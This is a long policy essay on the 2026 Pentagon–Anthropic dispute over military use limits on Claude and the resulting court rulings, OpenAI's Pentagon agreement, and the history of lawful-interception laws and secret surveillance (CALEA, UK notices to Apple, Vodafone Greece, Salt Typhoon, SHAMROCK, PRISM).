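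The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company wanted control over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, wrote in a memo that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor was using Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified this as the operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

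A commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier for permission during a crisis. But the calls would have concerned only the two prohibited uses, and Michael gave no example of Anthropic stopping an operation.

### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Hegseth made the designation twice, under different statutes, and the law sends challenges to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

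| | California case | Washington case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from a 2018 act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final ruling by that court | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic's speech did not cause the exclusion |
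| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Any error was harmless, since Anthropic got a hearing later |
| Practical result | The judge set aside this designation and the government-wide ban | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March. She relied partly on Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had to consider less drastic measures and explain the designation to congressional committees, but Hegseth's letters to the committees described no alternatives. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a copy of Claude running on a classified network. The government's lawyer knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change one without the Pentagon's consent.

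In August Lin made her decision final. She called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She pointed out that the government was discussing sensitive work involving Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which made little sense if officials thought the company was a saboteur. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and its claims against some agencies, including those that had done nothing to carry out the ban.

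The appeals court in Washington had been more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 act covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and he thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old versions forever.

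Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby verbs in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, it did not cover a supplier that openly enforces restrictions in its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Washington judges reviewed only the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude, under a broader definition, and said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They did not have to defend Trump's ban or Hegseth's threat to contractors' unrelated business. The rulings conflict directly over motive. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from it, as the majority held, but it doesn't explain why the National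 Endowment for the Arts should be unable to use Claude on its website, Lin's example of the ban's reach.

Neither case was over by late 2026. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its other case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that Congress's own records suggest it had different threats in mind. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the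 case, because it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified systems

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic. The next day it published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and announced three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two resemble those the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic.

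The contract language is weaker than the announcement. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The main policy, a 2023 directive, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. The original surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

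On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording on surveillance to their agreement. The new wording bars the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy can't loosen its limits, because the contract refers to today's rules. In the published extracts, only the weapons directive is cited with a date that clearly fixes which version applies. Protection against changes to the other rules may depend on clauses OpenAI has not published.

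OpenAI relies more on its technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that the company operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside military staff. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That claim is too strong, since a model in a data centre could select targets for any weapon with a working connection. Outsiders can't test whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch this.

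These controls are also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael listed the ability to alter a model's guardrails among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk, yet OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and can update them while the military is using the system. Anthropic had less control over Claude once it was on a classified network, according to evidence in the California case. The Pentagon could reply that it trusts OpenAI because the company accepted "all lawful purposes", but then the source of the risk would be the contract term more than the technology.

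OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the agreement. Doing so would put OpenAI in much the same position as Anthropic, and the secretary might be able to designate it too under the September ruling.

### What came out because of the quarrel

The Pentagon had published Hegseth's January order, so the public could already see that he wanted "any lawful use" in AI contracts. The dispute showed how that policy worked in a real negotiation. The lawsuits made public Michael's memo, the letters to Congress, accounts of private meetings and, by July, emails between Michael and Amodei. OpenAI published its clauses partly to explain why it had signed when Anthropic had not.

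If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's wording, there would have been no lawsuit and OpenAI would have had little reason to publish anything. Congressional committees received formal notice of the designation, but the letters contained less information than a judge later obtained. The most informative disclosures came from Anthropic, which was willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer and could afford to sue.

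How the military used Claude, including in the Venezuelan operation, is still secret. OpenAI's full contract is also unpublished. Anyone comparing the two companies' safeguards therefore has to rely mostly on what the companies chose to disclose and what came out in Anthropic's lawsuits.

### Whether a supplier should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own conditions, the rules for an operation could depend on which company's model an officer was using, and could change whenever that company got a new chief executive. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

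In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms, and Amodei wrote that the military makes military decisions. Lin likewise declined to rule on which uses of AI are safe. All three agree that the Pentagon could simply have bought another model.

The Pentagon's argument depends too heavily on the word "lawful". Congress has passed no general law on autonomous weapons, and the secretary can rewrite the 2023 directive on them. Agencies can also buy some data about Americans that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company, which may be why OpenAI wanted its extra clause. Allowing "any lawful use" therefore leaves decisions about autonomous weapons and purchased data largely to the executive branch. An elected president heads that branch, but Congress has barely voted on either subject.

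A supplier's contract is a poor substitute for a law. It binds one company, the parties can change it in private, and the people it is meant to protect usually can't enforce it. The supplier may not even know about a breach. Anthropic says it had no access to Claude on classified networks, so it would have depended on the military or a contractor such as Palantir to report one. An employee with a security clearance who found out could not tell the public. If a supplier refuses to continue, the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a competitor.

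Contract limits have the advantage of speed. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within days, while Congress can take years to pass a law. Such terms can restrain some uses in the meantime. But Congress could settle both of Anthropic's questions for every supplier by deciding when a person must approve a lethal strike and whether agencies may use AI to analyse data they buy about Americans. It could publish those rules without revealing any operation, and have cleared committee staff and inspectors general check whether the military follows them.

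## Interception built into phone networks and encrypted services

Congress has set public rules for secret surveillance before, in the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994). The act specifies what phone companies must build so that the government can tap calls, while each individual tap stays secret. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is also public, but it lets a minister impose duties on a single company through a notice that the company must not disclose. For almost two years, the British government would not say whether it had sent one to Apple.

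### What the 1994 law requires

Under CALEA, a phone company must be able to do four things:

- pick out one customer's communications and let the government intercept them without picking up anyone else's
- supply the data that shows where each call came from and went to
- deliver all this in a form that the government can send to a site away from the company's premises
- do so unobtrusively, protecting both other customers' privacy and the secrecy of the tap

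CALEA doesn't authorise tapping, so police or intelligence officers need a court order or other lawful authority for each tap. An employee of the phone company must also take part in switching on any tap at its exchanges, so the agencies are not supposed to be able to connect taps themselves.

Agencies can't use CALEA to require a particular design or to forbid a company from adopting a new feature. A phone company doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. It can therefore offer encryption for which only the customer has the key. The law also exempts "information services", which include online storage and electronic messaging.

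Congress authorised $500 million over four years to help pay for the changes. Companies did not have to alter equipment installed by 1 January 1995 unless the government paid or they later upgraded it substantially. The attorney general must publish a yearly account of what each company received.

Industry bodies write the technical standards. A company that follows a publicly available standard counts as complying with the law, and anyone who thinks a standard is deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, to set a better one. The FCC also decides whether companies can reasonably be expected to adapt newer equipment, weighing public safety against privacy, cost and the effect on new technology. A related section of the U.S. Code requires the FCC to make companies supervise the staff who handle taps and to make them keep secure, accurate records.

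Phone companies and privacy groups used this public process to fight the FBI. In 2000 they persuaded an appeals court in Washington to throw out four extra surveillance features that the FCC had required at the FBI's request. The FCC reinstated all four in 2002, so the challengers mainly gained a fuller explanation of why it required them.

In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers with their own networks and to internet phone services that connect to ordinary phone numbers. Congress had allowed CALEA to cover any service that replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service". In its Federal Register notice (2005), the FCC discusses reading that phrase to mean any part of what a customer once used a phone line for. Dial-up internet access was one such use, so broadband could count as a replacement. The FCC gave the companies 18 months to comply, and later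 set the deadline for 14 May 2007.

Universities and other groups sued, arguing that broadband was an exempt information service. They lost 2–1 in 2006. Anyone could read the FCC's reasoning and challenge it in court, but officials still greatly expanded the law's reach without a new vote in Congress.

### What the Wiretap Report counts

A separate law requires judges and prosecutors to report the wiretaps they authorise or use in criminal cases. Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, 24% fewer than in 2024 and 58% fewer than in 2015, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. About half were mainly for drug investigations. The average cost was $92,963 among wiretaps for which a cost was reported.

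Much of the latest fall came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose total dropped from 1,157 to 416. The agency explained that it had cleared a backlog of old cases in 2024, so the drop does not necessarily mean that federal agents were losing interest in wiretaps.

The report also contains some of the best public evidence on encryption. Investigators encountered it in 525 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them, more than a quarter of all the wiretaps authorised. This supports police complaints that encryption is a common obstacle, but the figures don't show how many investigations failed because of it, since detectives may have had other sources of evidence, such as informants, phone records or a seized handset.

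The wiretap figures are incomplete. For 329 of the wiretaps, the courts had a judge's report but no usable data from the prosecutor, in some cases perhaps because an investigation was still running. The courts also leave out submissions that fail their quality checks. The largest omission is foreign intelligence surveillance. *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), U.S. Courts' summary of the figures, confirms that they exclude it, so they don't cover the bulk programmes in which phone and internet companies took part.

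The report can only count taps that a judge approved, so its tables will not show when a criminal or a foreign spy uses a phone company's interception equipment.

### The Vodafone Greece case

From about August 2004 to March 2005, unknown people tapped around 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers, senior military and police officers, and the mayor of Athens.

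The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007). The intruders had taken over interception functions that the manufacturer, Ericsson, built into its exchanges for police use. Vodafone had received these functions in a software upgrade but had not bought the separate system for managing and recording lawful taps. The exchanges could therefore copy calls, but staff had no list of approved taps that might have exposed unauthorized ones. Vodafone and Ericsson later disagreed about whether Vodafone had known about the functions.

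In January 2005 some text messages failed to arrive, and Ericsson's engineers found the illicit software by accident while looking for the fault. Vodafone removed it within days, before telling the government. The removal probably warned the intruders and made them harder to trace. The public learned of the affair only in February 2006.

Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million that December, and the telecom regulator fined it another €19 million in 2007. Greek investigators came to suspect American intelligence, and in 2015 the authorities issued an arrest warrant for a man who had worked at the US embassy.

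The Greek case is the clearest evidence of the danger of building interception into a network, although CALEA did not apply there. The intruders needed much less of their own software because the exchanges could already copy calls. Proper records of each tap, which American law requires, would have made the misuse easier to notice, though skilled intruders might have falsified those too.

### Salt Typhoon

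Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers whom US officials link to the Chinese state. In autumn 2024 the public learned that the group had broken into American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine companies breached.

That November, the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and got into the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the FBI's wiretap targets to find out which of its agents were under suspicion.

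Nobody knows exactly how long the group was inside the networks. In December 2024 a White House official estimated one to two years, but in August 2025 the FBI said the campaign went back to at least 2019 and had affected more than 80 countries. CISA's director said her staff had first noticed the hackers on federal networks, without realising they were part of a larger campaign. That discovery helped investigators find the intrusions at the phone companies. The companies are required to keep records of every tap, but this requirement does not seem to have helped anyone detect the intrusions.

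The evidence against built-in interception is weaker here than in Greece. Security agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries reported in 2025 that the hackers had mostly exploited publicly known flaws in network equipment, which any large phone company might have failed to fix. The hackers could have stolen call records from a network with no interception system, although the system did give them additional data to steal.

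The FCC responded in January 2025 by ruling that CALEA already obliges phone companies to secure their networks. It relied on section 105, which requires companies to ensure that taps at their exchanges can start only with lawful authority. A hacker's tap plainly lacks that authority, but it is less clear whether the section also covers passwords and software updates across a whole network. In November 2025, under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the ruling as unlawful and ineffective, preferring to rely on voluntary improvements by the companies.

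The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that studied major breaches, had begun an independent inquiry into Salt Typhoon, but the inquiry ended when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

By late 2026, two years after the Salt Typhoon intrusions became public, Congress was still working on a response and had not replaced the binding rule that the FCC dropped. A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and data-centre space in the United States, and one of their networks appeared in routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon (DiMolfetta, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, 2026). In September, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill under which government and industry would jointly write voluntary security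 practices for phone companies (Starks, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, 2026). The bill also provides for independent certification (DiMolfetta, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*, 2026).

In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Within weeks, according to press reports, the British government ordered Apple to make sure it could read its customers' encrypted files.

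### How a British notice works

*Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Investigatory Powers Act lets a secretary of state, in practice usually the home secretary, give a telecom operator a technical capability notice. The term "operator" covers foreign companies that provide online services to people in Britain. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate for ensuring that the company can help with warrants. A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance decisions, must approve it.

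Even with a notice in place, officials need separate authority, such as a warrant, to obtain anyone's data. But a notice can go further than CALEA by obliging a company to remove encryption that the company itself applied. Before issuing one, the minister must consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the likely number of users. The government must also contribute towards the company's costs.

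The company and its staff must not disclose the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission. The minister can enforce this ban in the civil courts. Notices expire after two years unless the minister renews them with a commissioner's approval.

A company that objects can send the notice back for review. A technical board then examines the practical demands and the cost, and a judicial commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. During the review, the company doesn't have to comply, but it can't change its services in ways that would make it less able to help, such as by introducing stronger encryption. It can still withdraw encryption, since that makes it more able to help.

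All this gives the company several chances to object in private. Its customers have none, because nobody may tell them about the notice.

### The order to Apple

On 7 February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice in January requiring it to be able to provide encrypted material from users anywhere in the world. The Times soon reported that Home Office sources had confirmed the story. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that she had first heard about it from the press.

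The dispute was about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage service that keeps the encryption keys on customers' devices. Apple can't read files stored this way, even if it receives a valid warrant. Later that month Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and announced that existing users would eventually have to turn it off. That made British customers' files available to the police under a warrant, but it didn't meet the reported demand for access in other countries.

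Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep the whole case secret, including the names of the parties, and asked the judges not to list the hearing publicly. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, called a completely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step" and refused the request. They listed the hearing without names, heard the government's arguments in private on 14 March, and ruled on 7 April that the public could know who the parties were and what the case was about.

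The judges rejected the home secretary's view of the risk to national security, even though the test they applied strongly favours the government. They had to accept her view unless it was irrational or she had made a legal error. Their reasons are in a separate judgment that only the parties could read.

The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought their own case with two individuals. Since the government still would not admit that the notice existed, the tribunal planned to hear both cases on "assumed facts", with lawyers arguing about a hypothetical notice. This allowed more of the argument to take place in public, but Privacy International complained in *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* that the parties had to "sustain the fiction that the order does not exist". The tribunal refused to let WhatsApp join the case, although a ruling could affect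 its encrypted service. Computer Weekly reported that a filing based on the assumed facts described an order covering all iCloud data, not just files under Advanced Data Protection. That may well describe the real notice, but the government had not admitted it.

### A second order and the tribunal's confirmation

American pressure seems to have changed the order before any court could rule on it. On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, believed to cover only British users. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first case because of a "change of circumstances". *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) infers that the government replaced or substantially modified the original order. Apple sued again in July 2026.

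A freedom of information request about the notice failed. In February 2026 the information commissioner ruled that the Home Office could refuse to confirm or deny that it held the information, because the request concerned the security services (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Such a refusal is the British counterpart of an American Glomar response.

In September 2026 the government told the tribunal that ministers and officials had always refused to confirm or deny the notice. It said it had investigated the newspaper stories and found no official source, but it gave no details of the investigation. It also produced no assessment of whether the April 2025 ruling had harmed national security, as Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out.

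The judges also had a letter in which two members of the US Congress said Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. If so, Britain was deciding which branch of the US government Apple could brief.

Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed in their ruling of 19 November that Apple had received a notice. They inferred that the government had authorised the briefings to the press and had therefore already abandoned its own policy. According to Crane's (2026) summary in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, anyone with even a passing interest in the subject knew about the notice, and official confirmation would do no further damage. Keenan and Basri believe that no court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the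 government's wishes.

The judges did accept that publishing the notice's contents and all the evidence would harm national security. The government nevertheless described the contents within hours. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Apple had helped the police for years and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". It's hard to see why the government could volunteer this summary in November when its lawyers had argued two months earlier that even admitting the notice existed was dangerous.

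In early December 2026 the tribunal had not yet decided whether the notice was lawful. It had planned to hear the campaigners' case that month, but the parties agreed this was impractical and were aiming for the first half of 2027. Apple still did not offer Advanced Data Protection to new British users and had set no deadline for existing users to switch it off, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

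### What publishing the rules changed

Both countries published the general power. They differ mainly in whether outsiders can learn what a particular company has to build.

| | CALEA | Technical capability notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows what a company must build | Anyone who reads the law and the standards | The company, officials and the judges who review the notice |
| Encryption that the company applied | Must decrypt only if it has the key | Can be told to keep or create a way to remove it |
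| Who can object | Anyone, through the FCC or the courts | The company; others only if they find out |
| How the duty can change | New standards, FCC rulings or laws, all public | A private variation or a new notice |

Publishing the duty mostly helped people who wanted to argue about it. American phone companies, universities and privacy groups could challenge each extension of CALEA before it took effect, though they often lost. Privacy International and Liberty could challenge the Apple notice only because someone leaked it. By the time they did, Apple had withdrawn the setting. The government apparently replaced the first notice after negotiating with Washington, without public debate in Britain.

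Public rules also make it easier to see what a government gave up. Anyone can read the encryption clause in CALEA and plan a product around it. A company designing a service for Britain can't tell from the statute whether the home secretary will object, and it can't learn from any notices its competitors have received.

Publication did not make the networks safe. CALEA provides for public reports on how much money each phone company received, and the courts' Wiretap Report counts the taps that judges approve. Neither set of reports shows whether anyone has broken into the interception systems. American legislators could follow the spending and the use of wiretaps for 30 years without learning how well the phone companies protected those systems. Regular tests by outside specialists, with a summary published once the companies had fixed the flaws, would have given Congress a better chance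 of learning about the weaknesses before Salt Typhoon found them.

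## Secret surveillance with telecom and internet companies

From 1945 to 1975, cable companies gave the US government copies of their customers' telegrams under an arrangement codenamed SHAMROCK, which no court ever approved. The companies relied only on spoken assurances from officials, because they had no law comparable to CALEA, whose terms phone companies could read and dispute.

### Three cable companies and a spoken assurance

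During the Second World War, military censors had access to all international messages. In August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the companies that carried foreign governments' telegrams to let it keep reading them. The Church Committee, which investigated intelligence abuses for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, reconstructed the visit from Army documents.

An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". A vice-president of Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the practice illegal. The Army's representatives then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice-president that the company would not want to be the only one that refused. ITT's president gave in that day, and RCA's president was also willing, but both wanted the attorney general's approval. The companies' lawyers advised against taking part. Federal law prohibited anyone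 who handled a telegram from divulging its contents, and executives also feared that the communications workers' union would expose them.

The committee found no evidence that the attorney general, Tom Clark, gave his approval in 1945, but all three companies were taking part by early October. In 1947 companies demanded assurances against prosecution. Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he spoke for President Truman, gave ITT and RCA those assurances but warned that they could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office asked Congress to change the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, though not unanimously, and the Defense Department dropped the matter to avoid a debate on the Senate floor. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949. Nobody the investigating committee interviewed knew of any later ones.

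The programme ran for another 26 years, largely out of habit. Mid-level managers assumed that the arrangement had been valid at the start, and no witness could remember senior executives reviewing it. In 1968 a Western Union vice-president found the NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room. The company asked the courier who collected the film what the arrangement was based on. He said he was from the Defense Department and didn't know.

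The NSA inherited the programme in 1952. RCA began storing messages on magnetic tape in 1963, and within a year the NSA could search them by computer. It could now pick out the telegrams of Americans on its watch lists, which from 1967 to 1973 included peace and Black power activists. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies believed the government was extracting only foreign traffic, and none of their officials could recall asking whether the NSA was reading American customers' messages.

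### How the Senate found out

The committee assigned two staff members to investigate the NSA. One was L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer who recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he had little experience of foreign intelligence. In May 1975 a presidential commission gave the committee papers which mentioned that the CIA had provided cover for an NSA operation copying telegrams in New York. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the programme the same month. The NSA later explained that the telegrams had lost their value and that the risk of exposure had grown.

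The agency did not confirm the operation when the committee asked in June. In July it offered to tell only Senator Frank Church, the chairman, and Senator John Tower, the senior Republican. Newspapers then published parts of the story, and in September the agency gave the committee a detailed briefing. The agency objected to publication because the information was classified, but Church read the report aloud in a public session on 6 November.

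The companies had few records to offer because they had decided at the outset not to keep any, according to the report the Church Committee made public that day. The government's records were incomplete too. In March 1976, as the final report was going to press, the Pentagon told the committee that the NSA had "discovered" a file held by a junior employee. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives in April. Even a committee with subpoena power and cleared staff depended on the agency to search its own files properly.

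Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Under the act, the government must generally show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The act also created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance applications in secret, usually with only the government present.

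The act also set out when a phone company could lawfully help with a wiretap. The company needed either a court order or the attorney general's written certification that the law required no order. Either document made it immune from lawsuits, so its lawyers no longer had to decide whether to trust a defence secretary's word. Customers could sue a company that helped without one.

### Warrantless surveillance after September 2001

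On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect international calls and emails with a suspected link to terrorism, without orders from the surveillance court. He also let it collect phone and internet records in bulk. These records, called metadata, show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

One Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early legal opinions, and the White House did not let the NSA's own lawyers read them. In 2004 his successors concluded that part of the programme had no legal basis. Senior officials prepared to resign, and Bush changed the programme. This fits Pozen's account of deep secrets, in which telling a few more government lawyers can stop an illegal plan. But most of the surveillance continued without the public's knowledge.

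AT&T was among the most willing partners. Documents that the New York Times and ProPublica published in 2015 describe its "extreme willingness to help" and indicate that it began handing over emails and calls within days. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed in 2006 that the company copied internet traffic from its fibre-optic cables into a secret room in San Francisco.

Qwest, a phone company based in Denver, refused to give the government its customers' call records. According to a lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, the government asked for the records in the autumn of 2001, and Nacchio refused after learning that it had no warrant or other legal process. While defending himself against insider-trading charges, Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. A jury convicted him in 2007, and no court established whether his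 claim about the NSA was true. The refusal is better supported, and it shows that a company's lawyers could see the legal problem at the time.

The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Six weeks later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, but Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case, because the government and AT&T had already said so much in public that their cooperation was hardly a secret. Dozens of similar suits followed.

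Congress ended the lawsuits against the companies in July 2008. The FISA Amendments Act required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had given no help, or had acted on a written request stating that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. According to a Senate Intelligence Committee report, the companies had regularly received such letters. All but one stated that the attorney general considered the activities lawful, while the other, which covered less than 60 days, cited the White House counsel's view instead.

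Supporters of immunity argued that companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and might refuse to help next time if courts punished them. They said customers should sue the government instead. This argument is less convincing because suits against the government failed. Two district judges ruled that the warrantless wiretapping was illegal, but appeals courts threw out both rulings on other grounds. The immunity law also weakened the 1978 act's main protection, because companies had reason to expect that Congress would grant them immunity again if they accepted the wrong paperwork. Walker dismissed *Hepting* in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

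### A secret reading of Section 215

According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general that leaked in 2013, the press disclosure made one company uneasy about supplying phone records on the president's authority alone, and the company preferred a court order. The government used Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as its legal authority. That section allowed the FBI to obtain business records and other "tangible things" relevant to an authorised investigation.

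In May 2006 the surveillance court accepted that almost every American's call records were relevant to terrorism investigations. The government had argued that analysts couldn't find the few useful records without searching the whole collection. Phone companies then sent their records to the NSA every day, and the agency kept them for five years. Analysts could start a search only from a number reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, but they could then trace contacts up to three steps away from it.

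The text of Section 215 was public, but nobody could have learned from it how the court interpreted "relevant". The court did not fully explain its reasoning in writing until August 2013, and Congress extended the provision twice before then. The administration offered legislators a classified summary, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to other members, so many voted without having seen it. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who had read the classified material, warned that year that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government interpreted the law, but he could not tell them what that interpretation was.

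The NSA did not always follow the rules under which judges had approved the programme. In 2009 the agency admitted that it had been checking each day's records against an alert list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard. Judge Reggie Walton of the surveillance court concluded that a central protection had never functioned effectively. The court's judges had repeatedly approved the programme since 2006, relying on inaccurate descriptions from the government.

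### How PRISM orders work

The content of international communications came under a different law. In 2007 a surveillance court judge declined to go on approving the wiretapping in the form the government wanted. Congress passed the temporary Protect America Act that August, and replaced it in 2008 with Section 702 of FISA. Under Section 702, the NSA can target foreigners abroad without an individual court order, using companies in the United States. PRISM is its programme for collecting communications from internet firms such as Google, Microsoft and Apple. An order works in four steps:

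1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. They also write rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' data and searching the results.
2. The surveillance court reviews the certification and the rules, usually once a year, but does not approve individual targets.
3. The government sends each company a directive that compels it to help and to keep the help secret.
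4. NSA analysts choose a target and an identifier, such as an email address. The FBI passes the identifier to the company, which hands over the target's communications.

If the target writes to someone in Chicago, the NSA collects that message too. Officials call this incidental collection. They may later search the collected messages for an American's name or email address. Most of the argument over Section 702 is about these searches.

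In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published slides leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden that described collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies. The companies denied that the government had direct access. Later official accounts support their denial, describing a process in which companies receive identifiers and supply the associated data. This process leaves companies in control of their systems, but that distinction matters less to a customer whose email the NSA has selected.

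### Yahoo's secret challenge

Yahoo received directives under the Protect America Act in November 2007 and refused to comply, so the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. Yahoo argued that the searches violated its users' rights under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, because no judge had approved the individual targets.

The judges let Yahoo assert its users' constitutional rights as well as its own, and it could appeal. But the government gave the judges classified material that Yahoo's lawyers could not read, including details of how it would choose targets. Yahoo could not warn its users, ask other companies whether they had received similar directives, or seek public support.

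Yahoo lost before Walton in April 2008. The government then asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have totaled about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. Yahoo began complying in May, while its appeal was pending. In August the appeals court for surveillance cases upheld the directives, finding that foreign intelligence collection of this kind did not need a warrant and that the protections for Americans were adequate.

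The judges published a redacted ruling in January 2009 that left out Yahoo's name. Other companies could read the outcome, but for more than four years the public could not tell which company had resisted. Yahoo's users might well have thought more highly of the company had they known, so secrecy removed one of the few commercial rewards for objecting. The court files became public in September 2014.

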